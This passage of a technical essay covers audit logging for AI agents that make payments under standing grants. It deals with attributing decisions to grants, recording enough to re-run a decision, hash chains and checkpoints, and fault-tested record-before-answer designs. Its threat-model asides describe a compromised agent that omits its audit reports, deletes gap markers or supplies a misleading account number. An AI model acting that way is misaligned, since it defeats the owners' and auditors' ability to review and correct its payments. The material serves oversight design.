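| Rule that skipped the consent screen | no such field | no such field |

The `grantId` identifies the access that the agent used, but not how the agent got that access. Kumar's draft makes this worse by defining a grant as permission that the user has given. Anyone who relied on that definition would conclude from Beth's entry that Beth had agreed.

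A developer could write the rule's name into `metadata`, but the draft doesn't require it or define a name for the entry, so two servers might do it differently. External policy engines don't guarantee a record of the rule either, because the only thing the draft requires from them is an allow or deny decision. A server that kept only that decision would discard the list of determining policies that Cedar produces. The August successor avoids the problem for access that belongs to a person by requiring that person's own approval.

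### From the grant to the grantor

A grant's ID is useful only if someone can still look the grant up. x1agent keeps all grants in one database table, and each row holds the ID of the user who granted it, the time and an optional reason. The server never changes these details after it creates the row, so a grant's ID always refers to the same terms and needs no separate version number. When someone revokes a grant, the server keeps the row and adds the revocation time.

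x1agent's documentation states that a row "stays in the table forever", but the published table definition contradicts this. If an administrator deletes an agent, the database automatically deletes every grant that the agent held. Suppose the firm replaced its invoice assistant in May and deleted the old one. In June, the log entry for the Marlow payment would still contain the grant's ID, but the row with the owner's name would be gone. The firm should deactivate old agents instead of deleting them, or copy the grantor's name into each log entry.

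The person who approves a grant may be using someone else's authority. pliuz lets an approver hand over authority for a fixed period, such as a holiday. If the owner is away and the studio manager approves a standing grant on the owner's behalf, pliuz records the manager as the deciding user. A complete chain must also include the owner's name and the handover that gave the manager the owner's authority.

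### Two grants that both fit

On 22 February 2027, Tern Couriers sends an invoice for €40. Both G-17 and G-22 cover it. The studio manager wrote G-22 for courier bills, with limits of €50 per payment and €150 per month. Which grant allowed the payment?

Under a common test, one thing caused a result if the result would not have happened without it. If either G-17 or G-22 had been missing, the payment would still have gone out under the other. By this test, neither grant caused the payment, although it needed at least one of them. Courts face the same problem when two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, reach it together.

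In 2009, Paul Tyson, a member of the XACML committee, asked for a list of the policies that had led to a decision. The reply, in *new issue*, was that defining which of many policies was the "significant" one would be very complex, and its writer declined to attempt it for version 3.0. A system with standing grants has to choose some way to trace an approval to its grant, and there are at least three.

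The server can **record the first match**, as in the decision procedure described earlier, which stops at the first grant that fits and returns its ID. This is fast, but whether the first match explains the approval depends on the policy language. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that develops XACML further, includes a method called `first-applicable`, in which the first rule that applies decides the result. The policy's author chose the order, so the first match is the basis of the decision. Under another method, `permit-overrides`, one permit is enough wherever it stands in the list. The first match then depends only on how the server stores or searches its grants, and approval of the same invoice might be credited to the owner one month and to the manager the next.

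**The server can record all matches**, as Cedar does. It then has to evaluate every grant, but their order no longer matters. The owner can also use the record to count how many payments would have needed a prompt without G-17. If the server recorded only the first match, the owner would wrongly include the €40 payment in that count.

Another option is to **record every minimal set**, meaning each group of grants that together would have allowed the payment but would not have if any one were missing. Here the sets are {G-17} and {G-22}, which give the same information as a list of all matches. But if G-22 counted only together with another grant, G-30, the sets would be {G-17} and {G-22, G-30}. A plain list of the three grants would leave out the fact that G-30 could not have allowed the payment alone.

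The number of minimal sets can grow quickly. If a payment needs any two approvals and ten people have approved it, there are 45 minimal sets, and if it needs any five, there are 252. When each grant is sufficient alone, as with G-17 and G-22, recording all matches is enough.

### Whose budget pays?

The choice of grant also affects later payments. Suppose that before the €40 invoice arrives, G-17 has €200 left for the month and G-22 has €50. A few days later, Marlow Hosting sends a bill for €180. Only G-17 can cover it, and only if the €40 was charged to G-22.

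| Grant charged for the €40 | Left in G-17 | Left in G-22 | Result for the €180 bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G-17, as the first match | €160 | €50 | ASK |
| G-22, as the first match | €200 | €10 | ALLOW |
| Both, as all matches | €160 | €10 | ASK |

Recording every minimal set leaves the question open, because each of the two sets points to a different budget.

Charging both grants counts one €40 payment as €80 of spending. It also makes the monthly maximum depend on the order of the invoices. If small courier bills use up G-22's €150 first, they also take €150 from G-17, and the firm can pay €1,000 in total. If other bills use up G-17 first, the firm can still pay courier bills under G-22, for a total of €1,150.

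AADP's rule that every budget must have enough money doesn't resolve this, because an empty G-22 budget would then block a payment that G-17 covers on its own. The rule makes sense for several limits on the same action, such as a limit per payee and an overall limit, but not for two grants, because each grant is meant only to add permission. If the owner wants to cap all automatic payments to the three suppliers at €1,000, that cap has to apply across grants.

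The best arrangement is probably to record all the matching grants but charge only one, chosen by a fixed rule that is itself part of the policy. Charging the narrower grant first would keep G-17's budget available for bills that nothing else covers. The relevant part of the log entry might look like this:

```json
"basis": {
  "kind": "standing_grant",
  "matched": ["G-17 version 1", "G-22 version 1"],
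  "charged": "G-22 version 1"
}
```

If the payment fails, the `charged` field also identifies the budget the €40 has to go back to. onedoor already stores the exact change to each budget with every permit that reserves money.

### When the authority has passed through several agents

Suppose the invoice assistant gives the courier bills to a bookkeeping helper, which gives the payments to a payment helper. The chain from payment to owner now has extra steps:

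```text
payment of €40
  -> decision
  -> payment helper's grant       (depth 2)
  -> bookkeeping helper's grant   (depth 1)
  -> assistant's original grant   (depth 0)
  -> grantor
```

In DAAP's March version, a helper's token contains the user's identity, the agent that delegated to it, that agent's grant (the parent grant) and the number of steps from the original grant. The log entry contains the user and the helper's own grant, but not the parent grant. A reviewer can see from the entry that the payment was made on the owner's behalf, but needs the server's list of grants to see which agents passed the authority along. With the recommended limit of three steps, this takes up to three lookups, and the trace can't be completed if a grant is missing. Copying the original grant's ID into every entry would let the owner find all the payments that derive from it with a single search.

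DAAP's token can hold only one parent grant. If the assistant's authority for courier bills came from two overlapping grants, as with G-17 and G-22, the assistant would have to pick one when it created the helper. This settles the attribution in advance, but it lets an agent choose which grantor's name goes on the payments.

Claude Code can record a different kind of chain, one that shows which agent started which. When an administrator turns on tracing, which is off by default, a subagent's actions appear beneath the tool call that started it. This doesn't establish that the subagent had authority to pay, because an agent can start another without giving it that authority.

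x1agent avoids long chains by not letting agents transfer grants at all. A helper that needs permission asks the agent above it, which passes the request on until it appears on a user's screen. Every grant therefore comes directly from a person, at the cost of another prompt for each new permission.

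## What must the record keep so that a decision can be reviewed later?

The accountant now knows that G-17 version 1 allowed the €140 payment to Marlow Hosting, but not whether it should have. To find out, the accountant has to re-run the decision from the record. If someone who was not there can do this and reach the same answer, the record passes the re-run test.

Auditors already work to a similar standard. PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the US rule on audit paperwork, requires enough information for an experienced auditor with "no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what the original auditors did and concluded. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) asks that a reader with only the record and the items it cites be able to explain a decision, see how far anyone may rely on it, re-derive it and challenge it. Brandes was considering disputed decisions, such as whether a photograph may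 appear in an advertisement. Decisions under G-17 are easier to re-derive because none of its terms needs judgment.

A re-run can also expose a wrong decision. In one of Brandes's invented records, the rule was to flag any change made to a clinical trial's main outcome after the trial began enrolling patients, but the system flagged a change made before enrolment. The record passed Brandes's four automatic checks, which test for empty fields and contradictions but don't apply the rule. A reader who compared the date of the change with the date enrolment began would find the mistake. But if those dates were false, the re-run would repeat the error.

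### The fields and a sample record

To re-run a decision, a reviewer needs the four inputs described earlier: the request, the policy, the state and the time. AADP requires any two decision points to reach the same verdict when given the same four inputs.

The record also needs the original answer for comparison, the result of each rule, the attribution and the outcome of the action. Here is the record of the Marlow payment, with the hash and account numbers shortened:

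```json
{
  "decision_id": "8812",
  "decided_at": "2027-02-04T10:12:31+01:00",
  "request": {
    "agent": "invoice-assistant", "action": "pay_invoice",
    "supplier_id": "S-022", "amount": "140.00",
    "currency": "EUR", "account": "DE..4471"
  },
  "provenance": {
    "agent": "credential", "account": "enforcement point",
    "all_other_fields": "agent"
  },
  "policy": "sha256:41c7...",
  "software": "decision-point 2.3.1",
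  "state": { "paid_this_month": "310.00", "account_on_file": "DE..4471" },
  "rules": [
    { "id": "D-3 version 1", "result": "no match" },
    { "id": "G-17 version 1", "result": "match" }
  ],
  "answer": "allow",
  "basis": {
    "kind": "standing_grant", "matched": ["G-17 version 1"],
    "charged": "G-17 version 1", "grantor": "owner@studio.example"
  }
}
```

The server writes this entry before the payment and never changes it, so the outcome goes into a later entry that points back to it:

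```json
{
  "entry_id": "8815", "result_of": "8812",
  "reported_at": "2027-02-04T10:12:33+01:00",
  "outcome": "success", "bank_reference": "B-550913"
}
```

To re-run the decision, the accountant loads the policy whose hash begins with 41c7, sets the clock to 10:12 on 4 February and the month's total to €310, and submits the request. The accounts match, so D-3 doesn't apply. Every term of G-17 holds, and the answer is again "allow".

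Removing one field at a time shows what each contributes.

| Missing field | Question that nobody can answer |
| --- | --- |
| Request | What did the assistant ask to do? |
| Provenance | Did the account number come from the invoice or from the assistant? |
| Policy hash | Which rules were in force? |
| Software version | If the re-run gives a different answer, did the program change? |
| Running total | Did the monthly limit still have room for €140? |
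| Account on file | Did the accounts match on that day? |
| Time | Had G-17 expired, and which month's budget applied? |
| Rule results | Did the fraud check run, or did the server skip it? |
| Original answer | Does the re-run agree with what the server decided? |
| Attribution | Whose authority did the payment carry, and which budget did it use? |
| Outcome | Did the money leave the account? |

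The time is easy to get wrong in a re-run. The Rego version of G-17 calls a function that reads the clock, so a re-run in June would use June's date, and the grant would show as expired. Open Policy Agent's log has a field for the results of functions whose output can change between calls, so that a re-run can use the old values.

The state includes any changeable fact that a rule checks. Suppose Lindqvist Paper confirms its new bank account on 15 February and the owner updates the file. A reviewer who used the updated file in June would find that the accounts match and wrongly conclude that the denial of 11 February was a mistake. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) requires a record of only the state that affected the authorisation.

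The record must keep each rule's result, because a re-run shows only what the rule should have returned, and the server may have skipped it. When Shaw's system can't reach its store of counters, it refuses calls only for roles with the strictest settings. For other roles, it treats the counters as zero and decides anyway. It marks the affected rules "not evaluated", which stops a reviewer from mistaking a missing total for a real total of zero.

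The record should include the outcome because an "allow" doesn't prove that the action happened. In Shaw's tests with deliberately injected faults, 4,548 decisions (3.6%) reached the client after the product's client library had passed its 2-second limit. The log contains an "allow" for each, but a library set to block calls during an outage would already have refused them. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) points out that a log of actions alone can't represent denials or permissions that nobody used.

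### Full fields that contain no answer

A log format can require all these fields and still collect useless entries. Brandes emptied every field that the format allowed to be empty. The result still passed validation, although all 19 fields that should have explained the decision were blank.

Real records have the same weakness. Brandes examined 25 statements in which online platforms explained why they had restricted content, as EU law requires. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", the French word for "empty". The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements before Brandes checked the coding. Still, the findings suggest that a firm should regularly re-run a few of its own records, because an inadequate record is easier to correct while the missing facts are still available.

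The re-run must also apply the rules. *Brain API* (2026), a design for a system that chooses among several ways to carry out a request, compares its records with the log of an ordinary check that accepts or rejects one proposal. The log contained the answers to two of six questions an auditor might ask, and the new record contained the answers to all six. The comparison favours the new record because three of the other four questions concern a choice among alternatives, and the ordinary check never receives alternatives.

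The sixth question was whether a reader could re-derive the decision from the record alone, and the test procedure did so for all ten decisions. But it only picked the highest-ranked option among those the record listed as passing the policy. It didn't reapply the policy, so it would have repeated any error in that list.

### Versions or snapshots?

The record must show the grant's terms at the time of the decision, because someone may edit the grant later. For example, the owner raised G-17's limit for one day to cover the €280 courier bill, so the identifier "G-17" alone doesn't show which limit applied. The firm can preserve the terms with immutable versions or with snapshots. With immutable versions, each change to a grant creates a new version, the old one stays in storage, and the record includes the version used, such as "G-17 version 1". With snapshots, the server copies the policy's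 text into every record.

A snapshot stays readable even if the firm loses its store of old policies, and it goes along when someone exports the record. But a copy of G-17 alone may not be enough for a re-run. How much of the policy a reviewer needs depends on the answer:

- **Deny:** the deny rule that matched is enough, because it overrides everything else.
- **Allow:** the reviewer needs the matching grant and every deny rule, to confirm that none of them applied.
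- **Ask:** the reviewer needs every deny rule and every grant, to confirm that nothing matched.

A firm with 2,000 rules can save space by storing each version of the whole policy once, under its hash, and putting the hash in every record. Otherwise, it would have to copy many of the rules into each record. The reviewer can use the hash to find the exact text, then recompute the hash to confirm that the text is the right one.

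A hash also shows when a policy has returned to an earlier form. After the owner restores the €200 limit, G-17 is at version 3. If nothing else has changed, its rules are the same as in version 1. A hash that covers only the rules will therefore be the same too. Saha recommends hashes partly for this reason. Version numbers are still useful because they show the order of changes and are easier to talk about.

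To re-run a decision, a reviewer needs the original action, policy and state. In *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, the portable record contains only hashes of the action and state and an identifier for the policy. *Faramesh* claims that replay "requires no external data beyond the record itself", but its replay procedure looks up the originals. If nobody has kept them, a reviewer can only check whether a guessed action or state matches its hash.

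### What AADP requires

AADP lists the minimum contents of each log entry: the request, the verdict, the reason code, the configured and actual levels of autonomy, a timestamp and, for a result, a link to the decision it belongs to. It also sets a stricter requirement, that the log contain enough to re-derive every verdict in it. For a payment under G-17, the list doesn't meet that requirement because it omits the running total. Another part of the draft does require this state, but a developer working only from the list would miss it.

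The entry must also record where each value came from, if the source matters to the decision. In the sample record, the enforcement point took the account number from the invoice. If the assistant had supplied it, a compromised assistant could have copied the number on file, and the comparison would prove nothing about the invoice. Without the provenance field, the records of these two cases would be identical.

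A decision may also depend on outside evidence. Suppose the firm pays Lindqvist Paper only after a signed delivery note arrives. For each piece of evidence, Saha requires the record to show one of three results: the evidence checked out, it was genuine but contradicted the condition, or the decision point couldn't retrieve it. If Lindqvist's server was down, the firm should try again, but if the note is for a different order, someone should call the supplier. A reviewer couldn't tell these cases apart from a log with only "passed" and "failed". The entry must also name the method of checking so that a later reviewer can use it.

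The same request, policy, state and time can give a different answer if the software has changed. AADP writes amounts of money as text, such as "40.00", to avoid rounding errors. In the September revision, Saha reports that the reference implementation, onedoor, wrongly refuses amounts in this form when it checks limits on a call's arguments. After the planned correction, onedoor will permit those calls, so a reviewer who re-ran an old refusal would get a different answer. The draft doesn't explicitly require the record to include the decision point's software version, but the sample record includes it for this reason.

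### Decisions that used a model's judgment

Suppose the owner replaces G-17 with the instruction "pay our usual suppliers' small invoices", and a language model judges whether each invoice fits. Re-running the check may give a different answer even if the record is complete, because models often choose among likely words at random and a provider may update or withdraw a model. Yan's model, for example, sometimes gave the same tool different labels.

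The server can still make the rest of the decision reproducible by treating the model's answer as an input. It records the model's name and version, the exact text the model received, and the model's answer, such as "small: yes". A re-run that uses the recorded answer will return "allow" again. This confirms that the server applied the answer correctly, but not that the invoice was small, which a reviewer has to judge afresh. Asking the model again helps only a little. If it gives the same answer 49 times out of 50, the original answer was not a fluke, but it may still be wrong.

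For such cases, Brandes requires the record to state which part nobody can repeat. The same applies to a person's approval, such as the owner's approval of the €260 courier bill. None of the 25 platform statements indicated whether anyone could re-derive the decision.

Some systems give a risk score instead of a yes or no. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) recommends recording the score and a reference to the method behind it, but leaves the method's internal workings out of scope. If a score of 0.2 let a payment through, a reviewer could compare the score with the threshold but might have no way to check whether the score was right.

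Re-running a decision doesn't require the agent's reasoning, because whether G-17 allows a payment doesn't depend on why the assistant proposed it. AADP requires each request to include a written rationale, which the log keeps as evidence, but the decision point must not use it to decide.

### Detail and privacy

Re-running a decision requires details that can reveal private information about people. For example, a clinic's assistant might have a standing grant to e-mail appointment confirmations to patients. If the log contains every message in full, anyone who can read the log can read those e-mails. Saha recommends controlling access to the log at least as strictly as the actions it records.

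Leaving out the details makes a decision harder to review. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data it returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for assistants that watch a shared screen, logs its decisions without the screen text or speech behind them. This protects the people on the call, but a reviewer who has only the log can't check whether the software was right to hide a particular message.

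If the record stores only a hash of the request, a reviewer who has the original can confirm that it matches, but nobody can read the request from the hash itself. Someone may still be able to guess the request, however. G-17 covers three suppliers and 20,000 possible amounts, from €0.01 to €200.00, so it allows only 60,000 different payments. Someone who knows the suppliers' account numbers could hash them all in about a second and see which one matches. The server can prevent this by adding a long random value to the request before hashing it and storing that value outside the record.

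Three other methods keep more of the record usable.

| Method | Can a reviewer re-run the decision? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redaction, which removes fields before the server writes the entry | yes, if no rule used the missing fields | nobody can recover them for an investigation |
| Encryption, with the keys in a separate system | yes, with the key | whoever gets the keys can read everything, and a lost key makes the details unreadable |
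| Tiered retention, which deletes the details earlier than the decision | yes, until the details are gone | some disputes begin later |

Redaction works best for data that no rule checks. If the clinic's grant checks the recipient and the type of message but not the text, the log can omit the text. AADP allows redaction only when an entry is written, since nobody may alter it afterwards. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has a similar rule. The entry should also list what is missing, as Open Policy Agent's log does with its `erased` and `masked` fields. Without such a list, a reviewer can't tell whether an account number was redacted or the server never received it. If the server never received it, D-3 should have denied the payment.

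Encryption suits data that a rule did read, such as the patient's address or a supplier's account number. If the clinic uses a different key for each patient, it can make one patient's details unreadable by deleting that patient's key, without changing the log entries. This works only if no backup contains a copy of the key. After the key is deleted, the decisions about that patient fail the re-run test.

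AADP forbids deleting entries, which makes tiered retention harder. The clinic can keep the details in a separate store with an early deletion date and put only the decision and a protected hash in the log. For G-17, it seems reasonable to leave the supplier number and amount readable and encrypt the account numbers, because the accountant needs the amounts routinely but the account numbers only in a dispute.

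Old policies must be kept after the grants in them expire, so Saha ties their retention to the log's. G-17 ends on 31 March 2027, but the accountant's question comes in June, and others may come years later. If the firm kept its payment records for ten years, it would need G-17 version 1 until the spring of 2037, along with the deny rules in force when it was used, software that can still evaluate them, and the keys to any encrypted fields. If a clean-up job deleted expired grants in April, the accountant would have a complete entry for the Marlow payment but couldn't check it against the rules.

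## How can a reviewer know that the record is complete and unaltered?

The accountant can re-run every decision in the firm's log and still be misled, because someone may have changed an entry or the server may have lost one. A hash chain makes changes detectable because each entry's hash also depends on the entry before it, but it gives much weaker protection against loss.

### A chain of three entries

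Shaw's decision point keeps a separate chain for each customer and calculates every hash with this formula:

```text
h(i) = SHA-256( h(i-1) || JCS(e(i)) )
```

Here `e(i)` is entry number i, and JCS writes it in a fixed format so that equal entries always give the same text. `||` joins that text to the previous hash, and `h(0)` is a fixed starting value.

SHA-256 takes too long to work out by hand, so the table uses a toy formula that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the amount in euros and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 300.

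| Entry | Calculation | Stored hash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Marlow Hosting, €140, allow | 7 × 300 + 140 = 2,240 | 240 |
| 2. Tern Couriers, €260, ask | 7 × 240 + 260 = 1,940 | 940 |
| 3. Lindqvist Paper, €95, deny | 7 × 940 + 95 = 6,675 | 675 |

Suppose someone changes the first amount to €110. The formula now gives 210 for entry 1, which doesn't match the stored 240. If the forger replaces 240 with 210, entry 2 should have the hash 730 instead of 940, and once that is fixed, entry 3 should have 205. To hide a change to an old entry, the forger has to recalculate every later hash. (With the toy formula, changing €140 to €1,140 would go unnoticed, because the last three digits stay the same. With SHA-256, nobody can find such a match in practice.)

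Checking a chain is fast. Arslan (2026) verified a log of 100 million events in 254.5 seconds using a logging system called Janus, which is unrelated to the permission-testing platform of the same name described earlier.

But anyone who controls the log can recalculate the whole chain. The forged hashes 210, 730 and 205 are consistent with each other, so a reviewer who has only the log can't tell that it was changed. Kodathala acknowledges that a privileged user could rewrite the gateway's entire log, and that a reviewer could detect this only if someone outside held the latest hash.

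### Missing entries and checkpoints

If entry 2 disappears, the chain breaks because entry 3's hash no longer follows from entry 1's, but if only entry 3 disappears, the shorter log still looks valid. The remaining hashes, 240 and 940, are both correct, and the entries are still numbered 1 and 2 without a gap. A crash is also most likely to destroy the newest entries, and someone who has just misused the system would most want to delete them.

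A checkpoint solves much of this problem. It is a record, kept by someone outside the firm, of the log's entry count and latest hash at a certain time. If the firm sends the accountant a checkpoint every evening and one reads "3 entries, 675", the accountant can detect both the forged chain, which ends in 205, and the shortened one, which has only two entries.

Even if the operator signs the log, a reviewer needs the outside copy. In Janus, Arslan's software signs the log, but whoever holds the signing key could still write a consistent false history. Arslan has designed a way to publish the latest hash outside the system but hasn't built it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a similar weakness in another prototype, where a dishonest signer could show different histories to different auditors, who would notice only if they compared their latest hashes.

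Checkpoints often contain the root of a Merkle tree. The server hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of the results, and continues until one hash, the root, is left. With the root and 17 other hashes, a reviewer can confirm that an entry was among 100,000 without seeing the other entries. Beshane's prototype built and signed a tree of that size in 97 milliseconds, so a firm can create checkpoints frequently.

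Checkpoints need to be frequent because each one protects only the entries that came before it. In Shaw's exported logs, up to several hundred of the newest entries had no checkpoint yet. A checkpoint also cannot reveal that the server failed to write an entry. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a design for checking evaluations of agents, addresses this by having a separate component commit to each request as it arrives, so that a later omission is visible.

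The design firm can compare the record with its bank statement, which is an outside list of its payments. If a transfer on the statement has no matching decision in the record, either the payment bypassed the check or the server lost the decision. This comparison wouldn't reveal a missing denial, because a refused payment never reaches the bank.

### Writing the record before answering

The safest way to avoid missing entries is to store each decision before anyone can act on it. Beshane argues that if the decision point returns "allow" before writing the entry, a crash in between leaves an action without a record. A background queue only moves this gap, and a signature can't cover an entry that was never written.

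"Stored" has to mean that the entry will survive the crash. Databases can run faster by reporting success while new data is still in memory. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, calls this setting asynchronous commit, and its documentation warns against using it when a program will act in the outside world assuming the data has been saved. Beshane's prototype returns a signed receipt that states whether the record has reached the disk. If a write fails, it stops instead of continuing with a gap in the numbering.

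A receipt alone doesn't prove that the record is complete. *Beyond Memory* (2026), a design for long-running agents, points out that a system may sign a receipt for a write that the database then abandons, so the record may not exist. In *CATP* (2026), a design for authorising agents on a local machine, each receipt covers one selected entry and is no evidence about later entries or about logs that the operator hasn't disclosed.

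In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw tested how well this approach works when parts of the system fail. The decision point locks the end of the customer's chain, calculates the new hash, stores the entry in PostgreSQL and waits until the database has written it to disk. Only then does it answer. If any step fails, it returns an error instead of a decision. Shaw defines a complete record by five properties:

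| Property | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Answer recorded | For every decision a client received, the log has exactly one entry, with the same answer |
| Single record | No request has two decision entries |
| No phantom record | Every decision entry belongs to a request that a client sent |
| Chain intact | The entries are numbered without gaps and every hash is correct |
| Fail mode honoured | If a role must fail closed, a call runs only after a recorded "allow". If a role is only under observation, every call that runs leaves a decision entry or a gap marker |

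A gap marker is a note that a call ran without a decision.

To test the first four properties, Shaw did 70 runs, five for each of 13 kinds of fault and five without a fault. The faults included a crashed database, a cut network connection and a full disk. In each run, Shaw sent the decision point 30 requests a second for 75 seconds. Shaw caused the fault after 20 seconds and repaired it after 40, except when the fault was killing the decision point itself, which Shaw did three times per run. Each request had a unique identifier, and the client kept a list of the answers it received. After each run, a program compared that list with the log.

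The clients sent 155,946 requests. They received 125,112 decisions and 29,166 refusals, and got no answer to the other 1,668. The checker found no returned decision missing from the log, no request with two entries and no entry without a request. All 70 chains passed verification. When the disk filled up, the decision point used the remaining space within a few seconds and then refused every request until Shaw freed more.

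The checker had found no problems, so Shaw tested whether it could find one by crashing the database five more times with asynchronous commit switched on. This time, seven decisions that clients had already received were missing, at least one in each run. Clients had received all seven within a fraction of a second of the crash. Every hash chain still verified, so a reviewer who checked only the hashes would have accepted all five logs. The decision point had followed the same order as before, but the database had reported success too early.

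The main test found no lost records in 125,112 decisions, but this is less conclusive than it appears because nearly all the risk occurs around the time of a fault. Shaw therefore counts faults instead of decisions, which leaves only five trials for most kinds of fault. If one kind lost a record 45% of the time, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no losses in five trials.

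The study has other limits:

- Everything ran on one Windows laptop, with the database in a virtual machine. Shaw didn't test a power failure, two faults at once or a dishonest operator.
- The requests included no denial that blocked a call, so a decision like D-3's refusal of the Lindqvist payment never coincided with a fault.
- Shaw wrote both the system and the checker. The test with asynchronous commit shows that the checker can detect a missing record, but not that it can detect a duplicate or an invented one.
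- Outsiders can recalculate Shaw's counts from the published data but can't recheck the hashes, because the data doesn't include the logs themselves.

The study is still good evidence that this design works under ordinary failures, and stronger evidence that a valid hash chain doesn't prove that a log is complete.

### Why a recorded decision doesn't show that the action ran

After the database stores an entry, a crash or a slow network can still keep the answer from reaching the client. No protocol can guarantee that the client learns of the entry at the same instant it is stored. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests had a decision in the log, but the client never got an answer. The 4,548 late decisions have a similar cause. Nearly half of them came from failures of Redis, which holds the system's counters, because the decision point waited a second for each lookup before giving up.

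For the Marlow payment, the separate outcome entry in the firm's log rules this out.

In one case, the database stored an "allow" but crashed before confirming it, so the decision point wrongly reported that it couldn't record the decision. Shaw concludes from the code that if the client had tried again after the database recovered, the log would have contained two decisions for one call.

Other records also can't always show what happened. According to Oxide's *Audit Log*, the computer maker's audit log gives an operation the result "unknown" if no outcome arrives within a set time, currently four hours. The operation may still have succeeded. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) treats a signed receipt from another organisation as proof of what the receiver asserted, which may not be what happened.

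A complete log may still attach an approval to the wrong action. Arslan found that Janus had counted a person's approval of a proposal for 100 towards a proposal for 1,000,000. Janus had passed its own audit, which re-derived each verdict separately and so could not detect the mismatch. A re-run must therefore confirm that each human approval refers to the exact call that used it.

### What it costs to record first

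At 20 decisions a second, Shaw's server took an average of 28.6 milliseconds per decision, including 12.9 milliseconds (45%) to write the entry. One customer could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second across five repetitions, with a range of 19.4 to 63.9, while 99% of the answers arrived within half a second.

The limit exists because a chain can grow by only one entry at a time. If two servers added entries at once, both might use the same previous hash, so each write locks the chain, for about 13 milliseconds on Shaw's laptop. The disk accounts for only about 2.5 milliseconds of that. The rest is spent on messages to the database and on preparing the entry. Asynchronous commit, the setting that lost seven decisions, brought almost no extra speed. Its sustained rate was 59.6 decisions a second, which is within the normal variation.

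Beshane measured a far larger difference. With four threads on an Apple computer, the prototype handled 27,193 requests a second when it left records in memory and about 242 when it waited for the disk each time. The median delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. Beshane's program writes straight to local files, without Shaw's messages to a database, so nearly all of the delay comes from the disk. The disks also differed. A single flushed write to a local file took about 0.09 milliseconds on Shaw's laptop, whereas Beshane's prototype took about 4 milliseconds per record with one thread. Neither result can be used to predict another firm's speeds, and both assume that the drive has saved the data when it reports success.

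None of this matters for a design firm with a few invoices a day, but a company whose agents make hundreds of decisions a second would need several chains. In Shaw's tests, four customers with separate chains together got about 3.1 times as many decisions as one customer. The company should also keep the database close to the decision point. When Shaw added 100 milliseconds to every exchange between them, the rate fell to about one decision a second.

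### Designs that record afterwards

Many systems are designed in ways that allow log entries to go missing. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance* describes an agent platform that logs one event per tool call, after the tool returns. According to Shaw's survey of related designs, Open Policy Agent keeps its decision log in memory, uploads it periodically and drops the oldest entries when the buffer is full. Shaw also notes that the passport system Uchibeke tested refuses calls it can't check, but writes its audit record only after it has answered.

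AAuth has an audit endpoint, an address on the user's person server where the agent reports an action after performing it. It works only within a mission, the plain-language task that the user approved. The agent signs a report containing the mission's hash and the action's name, and may add the arguments and the result. The server confirms receipt, but in the September 2026 revision Hardt calls the endpoint "fire-and-forget" and recommends that the agent not wait for the confirmation.

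Hardt says the endpoint is meant to provide a complete record of the mission, but the design can't guarantee one. If the agent books a hotel and crashes before reporting it, or the network loses the report, the log has no audit entry for the booking. A compromised agent can also leave the booking out on purpose. If the user revokes the mission just before the report arrives, the server returns an error, and the endpoint's rules don't require the server to keep the report.

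AAuth also creates records before some actions, because the mission log includes the agent's requests for permission or for access to an outside service. But tools on the mission's approved list need no permission request. If such a tool also needs no access to an outside service, the agent's own report may be the only record of its use. The record is therefore weakest for these pre-approved actions, which work most like a standing grant.

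Recording an action afterwards does have advantages, because the entry can include the result, the agent doesn't have to wait, and a broken log doesn't stop any work. NovaFabric, a system that records agents' runs, has the principle that recording must "never stall or fail the agent", a phrase Arslan quotes. That is reasonable for finding bugs, where a few missing web searches do little harm, but a log that may have gaps is a poor basis for proving who authorised a payment.

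The loss can also go unnoticed in large systems. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway through which PayPal's staff and software reach language models. According to Shaw, the paper reports that the gateway's first queue for audit records, which ran in the background, silently lost data in production.

A firm can get both kinds of evidence by writing one entry before the action and another after it, as AADP does.

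### Refuse the action or leave a gap marker?

When the server can't store a record, the system can either refuse the action or let it run and note the gap. Shaw's client library supports both. In the second mode, the library saves a gap marker to its local disk before running the call, then sends the marker to the server later.

Shaw tested both modes in 20 further runs with 17,810 calls, and killed the database, the decision point or Redis in 15 of the runs. No call by a role set to fail closed ran without a recorded "allow", and every call that ran under an observed role left a decision entry or a marker. During the database crashes, the library refused 199 of 2,183 calls by fail-closed roles, and 62 of 1,888 calls by observed roles ran with only a marker. In the Redis tests, 65 calls had both a marker and a decision because the decision arrived after the library had stopped waiting, so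 adding up the two kinds of entry would count those calls twice. Shaw suggests linking each marker to the late decision, but hasn't tested this.

Tracekit, an audit system by Ghosh that Shaw summarises, blocks tools in the "closed" class while its signing service is unreachable. Tools in the "open" class keep working, and the service later signs a record of the gap. Ghosh killed the program 30 times in each storage mode and lost no confirmed record. Ghosh acknowledges that this test can't show what happens to data that hasn't reached the disk. The operating system normally still saves such data after a program dies, so a power failure would be a harder test.

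The case for refusing is strongest where someone could profit from the gap. If payments continued whenever the log was down, an attacker would have a reason to crash the log first. The server may also have lost the running total it needs to enforce G-17's monthly limit. A gap marker wouldn't help much, because it records that a call wasn't checked but doesn't show that the call would have passed. It is also stored on the client's machine, where a compromised agent might be able to delete it, and Shaw didn't test what happens to markers when the client crashes.

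Refusing actions that can't be logged also has a drawback, since every fault in the log then stops the agent's work. An attacker who can fill the log's disk can halt the firm's payments. For some tasks, the delay does more harm than the missing record. Suppose a hospital's agent warns nurses when a medicine refrigerator gets too warm. The warning should go out even if the log is down, and the hospital can use a gap marker afterwards to find which messages to check.

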